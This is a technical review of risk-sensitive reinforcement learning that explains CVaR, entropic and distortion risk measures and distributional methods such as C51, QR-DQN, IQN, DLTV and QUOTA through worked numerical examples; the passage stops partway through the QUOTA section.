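# CVaR and other risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement-learning exploration

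## What do risk aversion and exploration each ask of a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most algorithms rank actions by their average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that usually gives bad outcomes extra weight. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) cites finance and medical treatment as fields where decision-makers want this, since a strategy that does well on average can still do serious harm. A widely used measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and averages only the worst few per cent of outcomes.

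A risk-sensitive agent must also explore, because it starts without knowing what its actions lead to and can find out only by trying them. It seems that risk aversion would steer the agent away from the uncertain actions that exploration calls for, so it is not obvious how one agent can do both.

### Returns and their distribution

The usual model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode.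 Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less.

Because chance affects each step, one policy can produce many different returns. The *return distribution* gives the probability of each. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the mean of this distribution, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) extends the distributional approach.

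Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions. Action A always returns 4. Action B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 7. An agent that maximises the mean takes B every time, and over a thousand episodes it earns about 3,000 more than it would with A. That is a good choice if gains and losses simply add up, but a poor one if a single −20 bankrupts the investor or kills the patient. The mean doesn't show this risk, because an action that always returned 7 would have the same mean.

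### CVaR

The CVaR of a return at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the mean, and a smaller α means more risk aversion. For B at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are all losses, so the CVaR is −20. At α = 0.2, half of the worst fifth are losses and half are gains, so the CVaR is −5. At α = 0.5 it is 4, equal to A's return. An agent therefore prefers B when its α is above 0.5 and A when it is below.

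Proofs and algorithms mostly use another form of the definition, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) state in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*:

CVaR_α(X) = sup over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − X)+] }

Here X is the return, b is a trial threshold, and (b − X)+ is the amount by which the return falls short of b, or zero if it does not. Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the expected shortfall in proportion to the probability of a return below b. The whole expression increases as long as that probability is less than α, so the best b is the α-quantile, the return that marks off the worst fraction α. For B at α = 0.2, thresholds of 0, 10 and 12 give −10, −5 and −13, respectively. The maximum is −5, as before.

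A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. The shortcut is correct for continuous distributions and wrong for B. At α = 0.2 the quantile is 10, every return lies at or below 10, and the shortcut yields the plain mean of 7. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the error to outcomes that sit exactly on the quantile and bring in more than a fraction α of the probability. Their formula subtracts the excess and recovers −5. (They report the result as a positive loss under the name "expected shortfall", so their figure is CVaR with the sign reversed.)

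### Entropic and distortion measures

The entropic risk measure uses every outcome, but on an exponential scale:

U_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

The entropic risk measure is risk-averse for β below 0 and risk-seeking for β above 0, and it approaches the mean as β approaches 0. Liang and Luo show that when β is close to 0, the measure is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. B has a variance of 81, so at β = −0.01 the approximation gives 6.60, against an exact value of 6.56. At β = −0.1 the approximation gives 2.95, but the exact value is about −0.68, because variance does not measure how lopsided B's outcomes are. As β decreases, the preferred action changes from B to A near β = −0.05.

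*Beyond Expectation* (2026) proves that the measure increases with β for any bounded return. As β goes to −∞, the measure approaches the worst possible return, which is −20 for B. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) uses the opposite sign for β and notes that the field has no consensus, so readers need to check the sign in each paper.

Distortion risk measures change the probabilities of the returns and leave the returns themselves alone. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return. If a measure puts total weight w on the worst tenth of B's outcomes, it values B at 10 − 30w. The true weight, 0.1, gives the mean of 7. B falls below A once w exceeds 0.2, which means the agent treats the loss as more than twice as likely as it is. CVaR is the distortion measure that spreads its weight evenly over the worst fraction α of outcomes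 and ignores the rest. At α = 0.2, it values B as if the loss had a probability of one half.

| Measure | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR at α = 1) | 4 | 7 | B |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 4 | 4 | either |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 4 | −5 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 4 | −20 | A |
| Entropic measure at β = −0.1 | 4 | −0.68 | A |

### Coherence

Finance theorists call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions. Rojas and Lee (2025) explain each of them in *Ergodic Risk Measures*. In terms of returns, where higher is better, they read as follows:

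- Monotonicity: a return that is never lower than another must not receive a lower value.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to its value.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling the return doubles its value.
- Superadditivity: two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so diversifying never hurts. (Papers that measure losses reverse the inequality and call it subadditivity.)

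CVaR meets all four. Value-at-risk, the older banking standard, is the α-quantile, and it fails the last. At α = 0.15, B's quantile is 10, because the loss has less than a 15 per cent chance of happening. Two independent copies of B have a 19 per cent chance of at least one loss, so the 0.15-quantile of their sum is −10, far below the sum of their separate quantiles, which is 20. CVaR at the same level is −10 for one copy and −12 for the pair, which is better than twice −10. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) proves that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when its weights are non-negative, add up to one and never give a worse outcome less weight than a better one. Value-at-risk is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on worse outcomes.

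The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, and scaling all the rewards can change the agent's choice. At β = −0.05, B is worth 4.03, slightly more than A. If all the rewards double, B is worth −1.35 and A is worth 8, so the agent switches to A. This may be reasonable if the stakes have doubled, since many people would accept B with pennies at stake but refuse it with their savings at stake. It is a nuisance if someone has only changed the unit of the rewards, because β then has to change too.

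### Why an agent must try uncertain actions

The values in the table assume that the agent knows the probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate them from its own episodes, and it can go wrong by ending its exploration too soon. Suppose it tries A and B once each and then always repeats whichever did better. One time in ten, B's only trial returns −20 and the agent never takes B again. If its goal is to maximize the mean return, it then earns 3 less per episode on average than it would with B. A cautious agent can make the opposite error and overrate B. Ten trials of B contain no loss with probability 0.35, and until a loss occurs, B appears to always return 10, which beats A under every measure above.

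The simplest remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that currently looks best, and with probability ε it picks one uniformly at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the apparently worse one in 5 per cent of episodes. The random choices don't depend on what the agent already knows, so if ε stays fixed the agent tests B as often after ten thousand trials as after ten.

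An *optimism bonus* directs exploration toward actions the agent knows little about. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. A typical count-based bonus is c/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms choose the bonus so that the total is very probably at least the action's true value. They derive it from a statistical inequality, which adds a logarithmic factor.

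If c = 30, the gap between B's two returns, and B's first trial gave −20, then B's total is −20 + 30 = 10. A's total after one trial is 4 + 30 = 34, so the agent chooses A. A's bonus shrinks with each trial, and after 26 trials its total falls just below 10, so the agent tries B again. If B now returns 10, its estimate rises to −5 and its total to about 16, and the agent chooses it again. If an action is truly bad, the agent stops choosing it once its bonus has shrunk enough. Wang and colleagues adapt such a bonus so that the agent is optimistic about an action's CVaR instead of its mean.

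*Regret* measures how well a method explores. It is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used. It uses true values, so a lucky draw from a bad action does not reduce it. Standard regret defines value as the mean return, and CVaR regret defines it as the CVaR of the return. If an agent takes A in 80 episodes and B in 20, its standard regret is 240, because each A adds 3, and its CVaR regret at α = 0.2 is 180, because each B adds 9. A good learner's regret grows more and more slowly, but under epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε it keeps growing at a constant rate.

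### Two kinds of uncertainty

B is uncertain in two senses, which O'Donoghue (2018) illustrates with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. Flipping the coin many times reduces *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance of the coin's bias, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is the randomness of each flip. Similarly, the standard deviation of B's return stays at 9 however often the agent takes B, while the standard error of the agent's estimate of B's mean falls from 0.9 after 100 trials to 0.09 after 10,000.

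A learned return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the return itself. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) points out that a distribution over *values*, the possible means of the return, would represent the agent's ignorance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns against substituting one distribution for the other in exploration.

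The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Position* (2025) argues that it depends on the class of models the agent can represent. If B's loss came every tenth episode, an agent that counted episodes could predict it, though it would look random to one that didn't. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes, because only data from a different source can remove some kinds of ignorance. In exploration, for example, an agent that always takes A can collect a million episodes and still know nothing about B.

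### The apparent conflict

Risk aversion lowers the value of an uncertain action and an optimism bonus raises it, but the two can respond to different kinds of uncertainty. Risk aversion in the usual sense responds to the spread of returns (aleatoric uncertainty), while the bonus responds to the agent's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). If both responded to the same uncertainty, they would work against each other, and the larger would determine the net effect.

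The entropic formula can express either attitude, depending on its inputs. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to the agent's beliefs about which model of the world is true. Suppose an agent thinks B's chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. B's mean is then either 10 or 4, which average 7. The entropic measure of these two means is 6.56 at β = −0.1 and 7.44 at β = 0.1. A positive β acts like an optimism bonus, and its effect fades in the same way, because once the agent knows the chance of a loss, only one mean remains and β makes no difference. O'Donoghue bases an exploration method, K-learning, on this risk-seeking attitude towards ignorance and proves that its expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

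The same agent can be strongly averse to losses in the returns themselves. If its goal is CVaR at α = 0.2, B is worth 10 to it when the chance of a loss is 0 and −20 when the chance is 0.2. It should take B in the first case and A in the second, so it has good reason to find out which case it is in, and it can find out only by taking B. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not reduce the risk of taking B. If a loss is possible, an agent that takes B purely to learn about it is as likely to get −20 as one that takes B for the reward.

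## How does an agent choose actions by their worst outcomes?

To rank actions by CVaR, an agent needs an estimate of each action's return distribution. Distributional reinforcement learning builds the estimate for each state from the estimates for the states that follow, which is faster than running many full episodes from every state. Three systems from 2017 and 2018 made this practical. Later work still uses their methods but has had to correct how they apply CVaR over several steps.

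### Learning a return distribution

The starting point is the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which standard algorithms use to estimate the mean return.

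In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) built an Atari-playing agent, C51, on this equation. It is named after the 51 evenly spaced returns, from −10 to 10, to which its neural network assigns probabilities. After each step, C51 takes the stored distribution for the next state and action, multiplies its returns by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the 51 permitted returns, so C51 splits each probability between the two nearest ones. For example, if a result is 4.1, three quarters of its probability goes to 4.0 and one quarter to 4.4. C51 then trains the network to predict these new probabilities.

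C51's fixed range can make bad outcomes look less severe than they are. Action B from the earlier example returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. C51 would record the −20 as −10, so B's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be −10 instead of −20. C51 chose actions by their mean, which the fixed range distorts less. B's mean would be 8 instead of 7.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each application of the equation reduces the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions to at most γ times its previous value. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that categorical methods, the family that includes C51, converge when they learn from samples.

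The guarantee is weaker when the agent improves its policy as it learns. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, and Bellemare and colleagues show that some tie-breaking rules can make the estimated distribution alternate between the two forever. This doesn't hurt an agent that only maximizes the mean, but the estimated CVaR at α = 0.5 alternates between 0 for the first action and −1 for the second.

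### Quantile regression

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an agent that reverses C51's design by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. For each action, it stores N returns, each with probability 1/N. With N = 10, they estimate the quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For B, the correct values are −20 once and 10 nine times. Their average is the mean, 7, and the average of the lowest two is −5, the CVaR at α = 0.2.

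To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent minimises the quantile loss:

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1[u < 0])

Here u is the target return minus the current estimate, and 1[u < 0] is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.05, each unit of error adds 0.05 to the loss if the target is above the estimate and 0.95 if it is below. For B, the expected loss is 0.9 × 30 × 0.05 = 1.35 for an estimate of −20 and 0.1 × 30 × 0.95 = 2.85 for an estimate of 10, so the correct estimate, −20, has the lower loss. At τ = 0.15 the losses are 4.05 and 2.55, so the correct estimate is 10.

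The simplest version of the update moves each estimate by a small fixed amount:

θ_i ← θ_i + η(τ_i − 1[target < θ_i])

Here θ_i is the estimate of the quantile at level τ_i, and η is the step size. The estimate at level 0.05 goes down by 0.95η when a target falls below it and up by 0.05η otherwise. These changes balance out when one target in twenty falls below the estimate. Each target is the reward plus γ times a quantile of the next state's return, so the agent can learn after every step. QR-DQN does this with a neural network that outputs 200 quantiles per action, and it uses a version of the loss that is smooth near zero. Like C51, it chooses the action with the highest estimated mean return.

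The number of quantiles matters more for CVaR than for the mean. With N = 4, the lowest quantile level is 0.125, so all four of B's quantiles are 10 and the agent's estimate leaves out the loss.

Implicit quantile networks, which Dabney and colleagues introduced the following year, remove the fixed levels. The network takes τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level, so the agent can estimate any quantile. Training uses the same loss at randomly drawn levels. To estimate CVaR at level α, the agent draws levels uniformly between 0 and α and averages the resulting quantiles. For B at α = 0.2, about half of the draws fall below 0.1 and give −20, the rest give 10, and the average is about −5. The agent uses 32 draws for each action and takes the action with the highest average. It uses the same rule to pick the next action when computing its training targets.

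Dabney and colleagues tried several risk attitudes on six Atari games. CVaR at α = 0.1 raised the average score in Asterix and Assault and lowered it somewhat in Q*bert and Space Invaders. They could not fully explain the gains, but suggested that caution keeps the player alive longer, which often brings more points. Because they reported average scores, the experiment does not show whether the lowest scores improved. They left open whether the method converges when it chooses actions by CVaR.

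### Why the best CVaR in each state can be wrong

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. Either way, the agent reaches the same state, where it chooses between A, which always gives a reward of 4, and B. Its objective is to maximise the CVaR of the total undiscounted reward at α = 0.2.

If the agent looks only at the second step, A has a CVaR of 4 and B has a CVaR of −5, so it always chooses A. But it could also let its choice depend on the first reward, which gives four possible plans:

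| Action after a first reward of 0 | Action after a first reward of 20 | CVaR of the total at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 |
| A | B | 2.4 |
| B | A | 7 |
| B | B | 3 |

The best plan takes B after 0 and A after 20. Episodes that begin with 20 then total 24, so the worst fifth are exactly the episodes that began with 0. CVaR averages within that fifth, so after a 0 the agent should take B, which has the higher mean. After a 20, a loss from B would bring the total down to 0 and put the episode among the worst fifth, so the agent should take A.

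The example also shows what *time inconsistency* means. At the start of the episode, the agent's best plan is to take B if the first reward is 0. But if it gets the 0 and then computes the CVaR of the remaining return at the same α, it prefers A and abandons the plan.

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that choosing the best CVaR in each state can fail even if the best policy needs no memory and takes the same action every time it visits a state. In one of their examples, an episode ends at once with a reward of 1 or, with probability p, continues to a second state with no reward so far. There the agent chooses between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.2 the gamble's own CVaR is 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.1. If p = 0.3, the CVaR of the whole episode is then 0.1, but the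 gamble would raise it to 0.55 because only 9 per cent of episodes would end with 0. The agent chooses badly because it evaluates the second state as if every episode reached it, when only 30 per cent do.

### Adding a budget to the state

The agent's usual state often leaves out the rewards it has already received. Bellemare and colleagues noticed an effect of this in Pong, where the C51 agent could not stop predicting a point it had already scored. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed that a CVaR-maximising agent needs to add only one number to its state.

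Their method starts from the threshold formula for CVaR, the maximum over b of b − (1/α)E[(b − X)+]. For a fixed b, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall, E[(b − X)+]. The agent treats b as a budget that it still has to earn and subtracts each reward as it arrives. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this construction for episodes of fixed length. If W(s, b) is the smallest expected shortfall from state s with budget b left, the recursion is:

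W(s, b) = min over a of E[W(S′, b − R)], with W = max(b, 0) at the end of the episode

The best CVaR is then the maximum over b of b − W(s₀, b)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. With discounting, the new budget is (b − R)/γ, and the right-hand side of the recursion for W is multiplied by γ.

In the two-step example, suppose the budget starts at 10. After a first reward of 0, the agent still has 10 to earn. A has a shortfall of 6 and B has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the agent takes B. After a first reward of 20, the budget is −10, meaning the agent is 10 ahead. A has no shortfall and B has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent takes A. The expected shortfall over the whole episode is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the CVaR is 10 − 0.6/0.2 = 7. Starting budgets of 4 and 30 give lower values, 4 and −5. α is used only in this last search over b, so an agent that has computed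 W for every budget can find the best policy for any α.

Lim and Malik correctly remark that an agent can take more risk once it has collected enough reward, but CVaR gives it no reason to. If the first reward were 40, A and B would both have zero shortfall, because even a loss of 20 would leave the agent above its budget of 10. The agent would be indifferent between them, although B has the higher average reward.

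The budget is continuous, which makes learning harder because, as Lim and Malik point out, an agent may have to experience the same transition many times under different budgets. To avoid this, they store one return distribution for each state and action and use the budget only to choose actions. They prove that the right policy is stable under their update in some cases where it needs no memory, but they leave open whether learning reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) raises the same objection and proposes a trajectory-based form of Q-learning that has a convergence proof and works for other risk measures.

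### Nested CVaR

Another repair is to change the goal. Everything so far concerns *static* CVaR, which applies to the total return once. *Nested* CVaR applies the measure again at every step:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α[R + γ max over a′ of D(S′, a′)]

This is a Bellman equation in the ordinary sense. Repeated application converges to a single solution, and the best policy depends only on the current state. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that nested measures are time-consistent and have Bellman equations, but static ones are often easier to interpret.

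Nested and static CVaR can give very different values. Suppose each of two steps pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.2, nested CVaR counts only the bad outcome at each step, so its value is 0, even though only 4 per cent of episodes have a total of 0. Static CVaR averages the worst 20 per cent of episodes, most of which include one payment of 10, so its value is 8. As the number of steps grows, nested CVaR depends on increasingly rare runs of bad outcomes.

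Nested CVaR is usually more conservative than static CVaR, but Lim and Malik show that it can also be too optimistic. Suppose the first step leads to a sure payoff of 6 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.2, the gamble has a CVaR of 5. The worst fifth of first steps all lead to the gamble, so the nested CVaR is also 5. The static CVaR is only 3.5, because the worst fifth of episodes includes every 0 and every 6.

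An implicit quantile network that picks actions by CVaR does not maximise nested CVaR either, because it passes back the distribution of the actual return rather than a value that already includes CVaR at later steps. Lim and Malik give an example in which this makes it choose the wrong action under nested CVaR.

### Why the entropic measure works step by step

The entropic risk measure needs neither a budget nor a change of goal. Without discounting, its Bellman equation is:

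V(s) = max over a of (1/β) log E[exp(β(R + V(S′)))]

The equation works because of two properties. First, adding a sure amount to two returns does not change which one ranks higher, so the agent can ignore rewards it has already received. Second, if one return ranks higher than another, it still does when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third return. Liang and Luo call this second property independence and base their algorithms on it. CVaR has the first property but not the second. In the two-step example, A is better than B after a first reward of 0, but mixing each with the outcomes after a reward of 20 reverses the order.

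An entropic agent with β = −0.1 takes A after either first reward, and one with β = −0.01 takes B after either. With discounting, however, the agent's best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed. The entropic value of γX at β equals γ times the entropic value of X at γβ, so β is multiplied by γ at each step, and the agent is less risk-averse about later rewards.

### Distributional dynamic programming

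*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) examines which goals an agent can optimise by working backwards through return distributions. It cites an earlier result by Marthe and colleagues for undiscounted episodes of limited length. If the agent sees only the ordinary state in these episodes, the method can optimise the mean and exponential utilities, which include the entropic measure, but no other goals.

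Ávila Pires and colleagues expand the list by adding *stock*, the negative of the remaining budget. Their method stores a full return distribution for each pair of state and stock. In each round, it shifts each action's distribution by the stock, picks the action that scores best on the chosen objective, and updates the stored distribution to match.

They prove that this works for episodes of limited length if the objective meets two conditions. Its preferences must stay the same after mixing, as the entropic measure's do, and when every return is multiplied by γ. If either condition is not met, they can construct a problem in which the method fails. CVaR does not meet the mixing condition, but the expected shortfall for a given stock does. The agent can therefore minimise the expected shortfall for every stock first, then search for the best starting stock.

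If episodes can go on forever, the method needs discounting, and a small change in the return distribution must change the objective by at most a proportional amount. The probability that the return is above zero doesn't meet this second condition. Suppose an agent wants to maximise that probability and can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting any finite number of steps doesn't lower the probability, because the discounted reward is still above zero. The method can therefore produce a policy that waits at every step and never takes the reward. Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem. For objectives that meet all the conditions, the gap to the best possible value shrinks in proportion to γ^n after n rounds, even though the stored distributions may never converge.

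Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a deep-learning version, and they could make a single agent aim for different scores in Pong by changing its starting stock. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), by Moghimi and Ku, develops a related method for static spectral risk measures, which include CVaR. In *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025), Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz derive a Bellman equation for objectives that depend on the distribution of the accumulated reward.

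### Spreading the reward over the episode

A practical weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's recursion is that it has no rewards along the way, so the agent gets no feedback until the episode ends and the shortfall is counted. If the episode never ends, a program that starts with W = 0 everywhere multiplies zeros by γ and keeps W = 0 forever. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero is the only bounded solution of the recursion. The correct solution is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the budget grows. The original convergence guarantee holds only for starting functions of a special form.

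They solve this by giving the agent a reward at every step for reducing its shortfall:

adjusted reward = max(b, 0) − max(b − R, 0)

With a budget of 10, a reward of 20 counts as only 10, since the agent needs no more than that, and leaves the agent 10 ahead. If it then loses 20, the loss counts as −10 because the surplus covers the rest. Over the episode, the adjusted rewards add up to the starting budget (or zero, if the budget is negative) minus the final shortfall, so maximising their sum minimises the shortfall. With discounting, the sum stays within fixed limits. Muni and colleagues prove that each application of the new Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most γ from any bounded starting point, and that the equation's solution gives the exact optimal static CVaR.

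A computer still has to round the budget to a grid. Suppose the rewards are never positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant. Rounding the budget up then gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, because the agent seems to have more left to earn, and rounding it down gives an upper bound. Each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the true value, where Δ is the grid spacing. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.9. A smaller α makes the goal more cautious and requires a finer grid for the same guarantee.

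Muni and colleagues also give a Q-learning version, which learns from experience without a model of the environment. From one real transition, it can calculate what the next budget would have been for every starting budget on the grid, so it updates them all at once without repeating the transition under each budget.

They tested both versions on a simulated robot that incurs a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. With about 5,000 budget levels, a single training run produced policies for every α. As α fell, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters, and at small α its CVaR was better than a mean-maximising robot's. Q-learning closely matched the version that knew the environment, except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

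The experiments cover only a small environment where the agent can store its values in a table. Muni and colleagues report that a popular shortcut from 2015, which splits static CVaR into a separate CVaR problem for each next state, does not find the best policy. A 2026 method by Kim and Min learns both the size and the probability of the tail, but works only for episodes of limited length.

The Q-learning version converges with probability one, but only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that stops trying B after one early loss does not meet this condition, even if it calculates CVaR accurately.

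## Can the spread of possible returns guide exploration?

An agent that learns return distributions could use their spread as an optimism bonus. Early in training, the learned distribution for an unfamiliar action may be wide simply because the agent knows little about it. The agent could add a measure of this spread to each action's mean return and take the action with the highest total. This needs little extra computation and avoids counting visits, which is impractical in a video game where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. An agent that chooses this way seeks risk during training, even if its final goal is to maximize the mean or the CVaR.

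### Why the raw spread misleads

The learned spread mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* that the two are hard to separate partway through training, so the agent cannot easily estimate how much of the spread will disappear.

Their counterexample is a bandit, a problem with a single state, in which each action is called an arm. There are ten arms with normally distributed rewards, and their means come from a standard normal distribution. The best arm has a standard deviation of 1 and the other nine have a standard deviation of 5. The agent takes the arm with the highest value of

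mean + c × standard deviation

where c is a constant and both quantities come from the learned quantiles. The best of ten such means is typically about 1.5. With c = 1, that arm scores 2.5, while a noisy arm with a mean of 0 scores 5. More data doesn't help, because the agent prefers the noisy arm even when it knows both distributions exactly. Its regret keeps growing at a constant rate, and the naive rule did badly in their test.

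### A bonus that fades

Mavrin and colleagues change the rule in two ways. They multiply the spread by a factor that shrinks over time:

c_t = c √(log t / t)

Here t is the number of steps so far. The rate is based on the classical theory of quantile regression, in which estimation error shrinks at about the same speed. With c = 1 and both distributions known, the agent in the example would switch to the better arm at about step 22. In the bandit test, the fading bonus did much better than the constant one.

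They also replace the variance with a *left-truncated variance*, which measures only the upper half of the distribution:

σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θ_{N/2} − θ_i)², summed from i = N/2 to N

The θ_i are the N learned quantiles in increasing order, and θ_{N/2} is the median. Action B from the earlier example, which returns 10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, has a standard deviation of 9. With ten quantiles, its σ₊ is 0 because none of its returns are above the median. An action that returns 0 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise has the same standard deviation, but its σ₊ is 6.7, so the agent gets a bonus for a possible large gain but not for a possible large loss.

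The full rule, known as DLTV (decaying left-truncated variance), is to take the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + c_t σ₊(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the average of the quantiles. It replaces epsilon-greedy exploration entirely. The agent also uses it to choose the next action in its training targets, so optimism about later states carries back to earlier ones.

The evidence for the truncation is weaker than that for the fading. Mavrin and colleagues tested it on a bandit with lopsided rewards and report that it clearly beat the ordinary variance. But as they describe the test, the best arm has a long tail of low rewards, while the other arms have long tails of high rewards. The truncated bonus should then favour the wrong arms, so the result is hard to explain. Upper quantiles are also difficult to learn. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*,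 note that quantile estimates are often unstable in the tails because few observations fall there. This instability carries over to any bonus built on those quantiles.

Mavrin and colleagues added the rule to QR-DQN, the quantile-regression agent, and tested it on Atari games. They used c = 50, so the multiplier falls from about 4.2 after 1,000 steps to 0.06 after 10 million, the length of training. Over 49 games with three runs each, cumulative reward during training was on average 483 per cent higher than QR-DQN's. Such an average can depend heavily on a few games in which the baseline scores very little, and the largest gains came in games that are hard to explore, such as Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. The new agent did better in 12 of 14 hard games. Keeping the multiplier constant made performance much worse in Venture.

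They also trained the agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a small reward for progress and a penalty of 1 for each infraction. It reached near-optimal rewards about twice as fast as QR-DQN. They then ran the trained agent for 1,000 episodes choosing actions by their mean return, and for another 1,000 choosing them by the 0.1-quantile of their return, which is a cautious rule.

| Measure | Choosing by 0.1-quantile | Choosing by mean |
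|---|---|---|
| Total distance (km) | 104.69 | 98.66 |
| Km between entries into the opposite lane | 4.55 | 1.35 |
| Km between collisions with static objects | no collisions | 3.54 |
| Km between collisions with cars | 0.70 | 1.53 |
| Km between collisions with pedestrians | 52.33 | 16.41 |
| Average impact of collisions with cars | 497 | 1,079 |

Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the cautious rule is safer on almost every measure, but it led to many more collisions with cars. Dividing the distances gives about 150 for the cautious rule and 64 for the mean. The total number of infractions is nearly the same, about 175 and 171. With the cautious rule, the agent hit two pedestrians instead of six and hit cars less hard. The test does show that an agent can explore optimistically and then act cautiously on the distribution it has learned.

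### Choosing among quantiles

The fading bonus always favours high returns, but some tasks need the opposite. *QUOTA* (Zhang, Mavrin and colleagues, 2018) shows this with two chains of states. In each, the agent can move left along the chain or move up, which ends the episode. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 10, so the best policy is always to move left.

In the first chain, moving up gives a reward of 0, and each move left gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Until the agent has reached the end, both actions have a mean return of 0, so an agent that compares means has no reason to keep moving left. A high quantile of the return from moving left is above 0, so an agent that chooses actions by that quantile soon finds the reward of 10 at the end.

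In the second chain, each move left gives a reward of −0.1, and the noise is now in moving up, which ends the episode with a random reward whose mean is 0. An optimistic agent, which judges actions by a high quantile of their returns, is drawn to moving up, while a pessimistic agent, which uses a low quantile, avoids it and stays in the chain. As the chains got longer, the optimistic agent was the fastest to find the best policy in the first chain but did poorly in the second. The pessimistic agent was the fastest in the second but did poorly in the first, and agents that used the mean did poorly in both.

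QUOTA, short for quantile option architecture, learns which attitude to use. It splits the N quantiles into M windows of K = N/M neighbours and averages each window:

Q_j(s, a) = (1/K) × (sum of the quantiles in window j)

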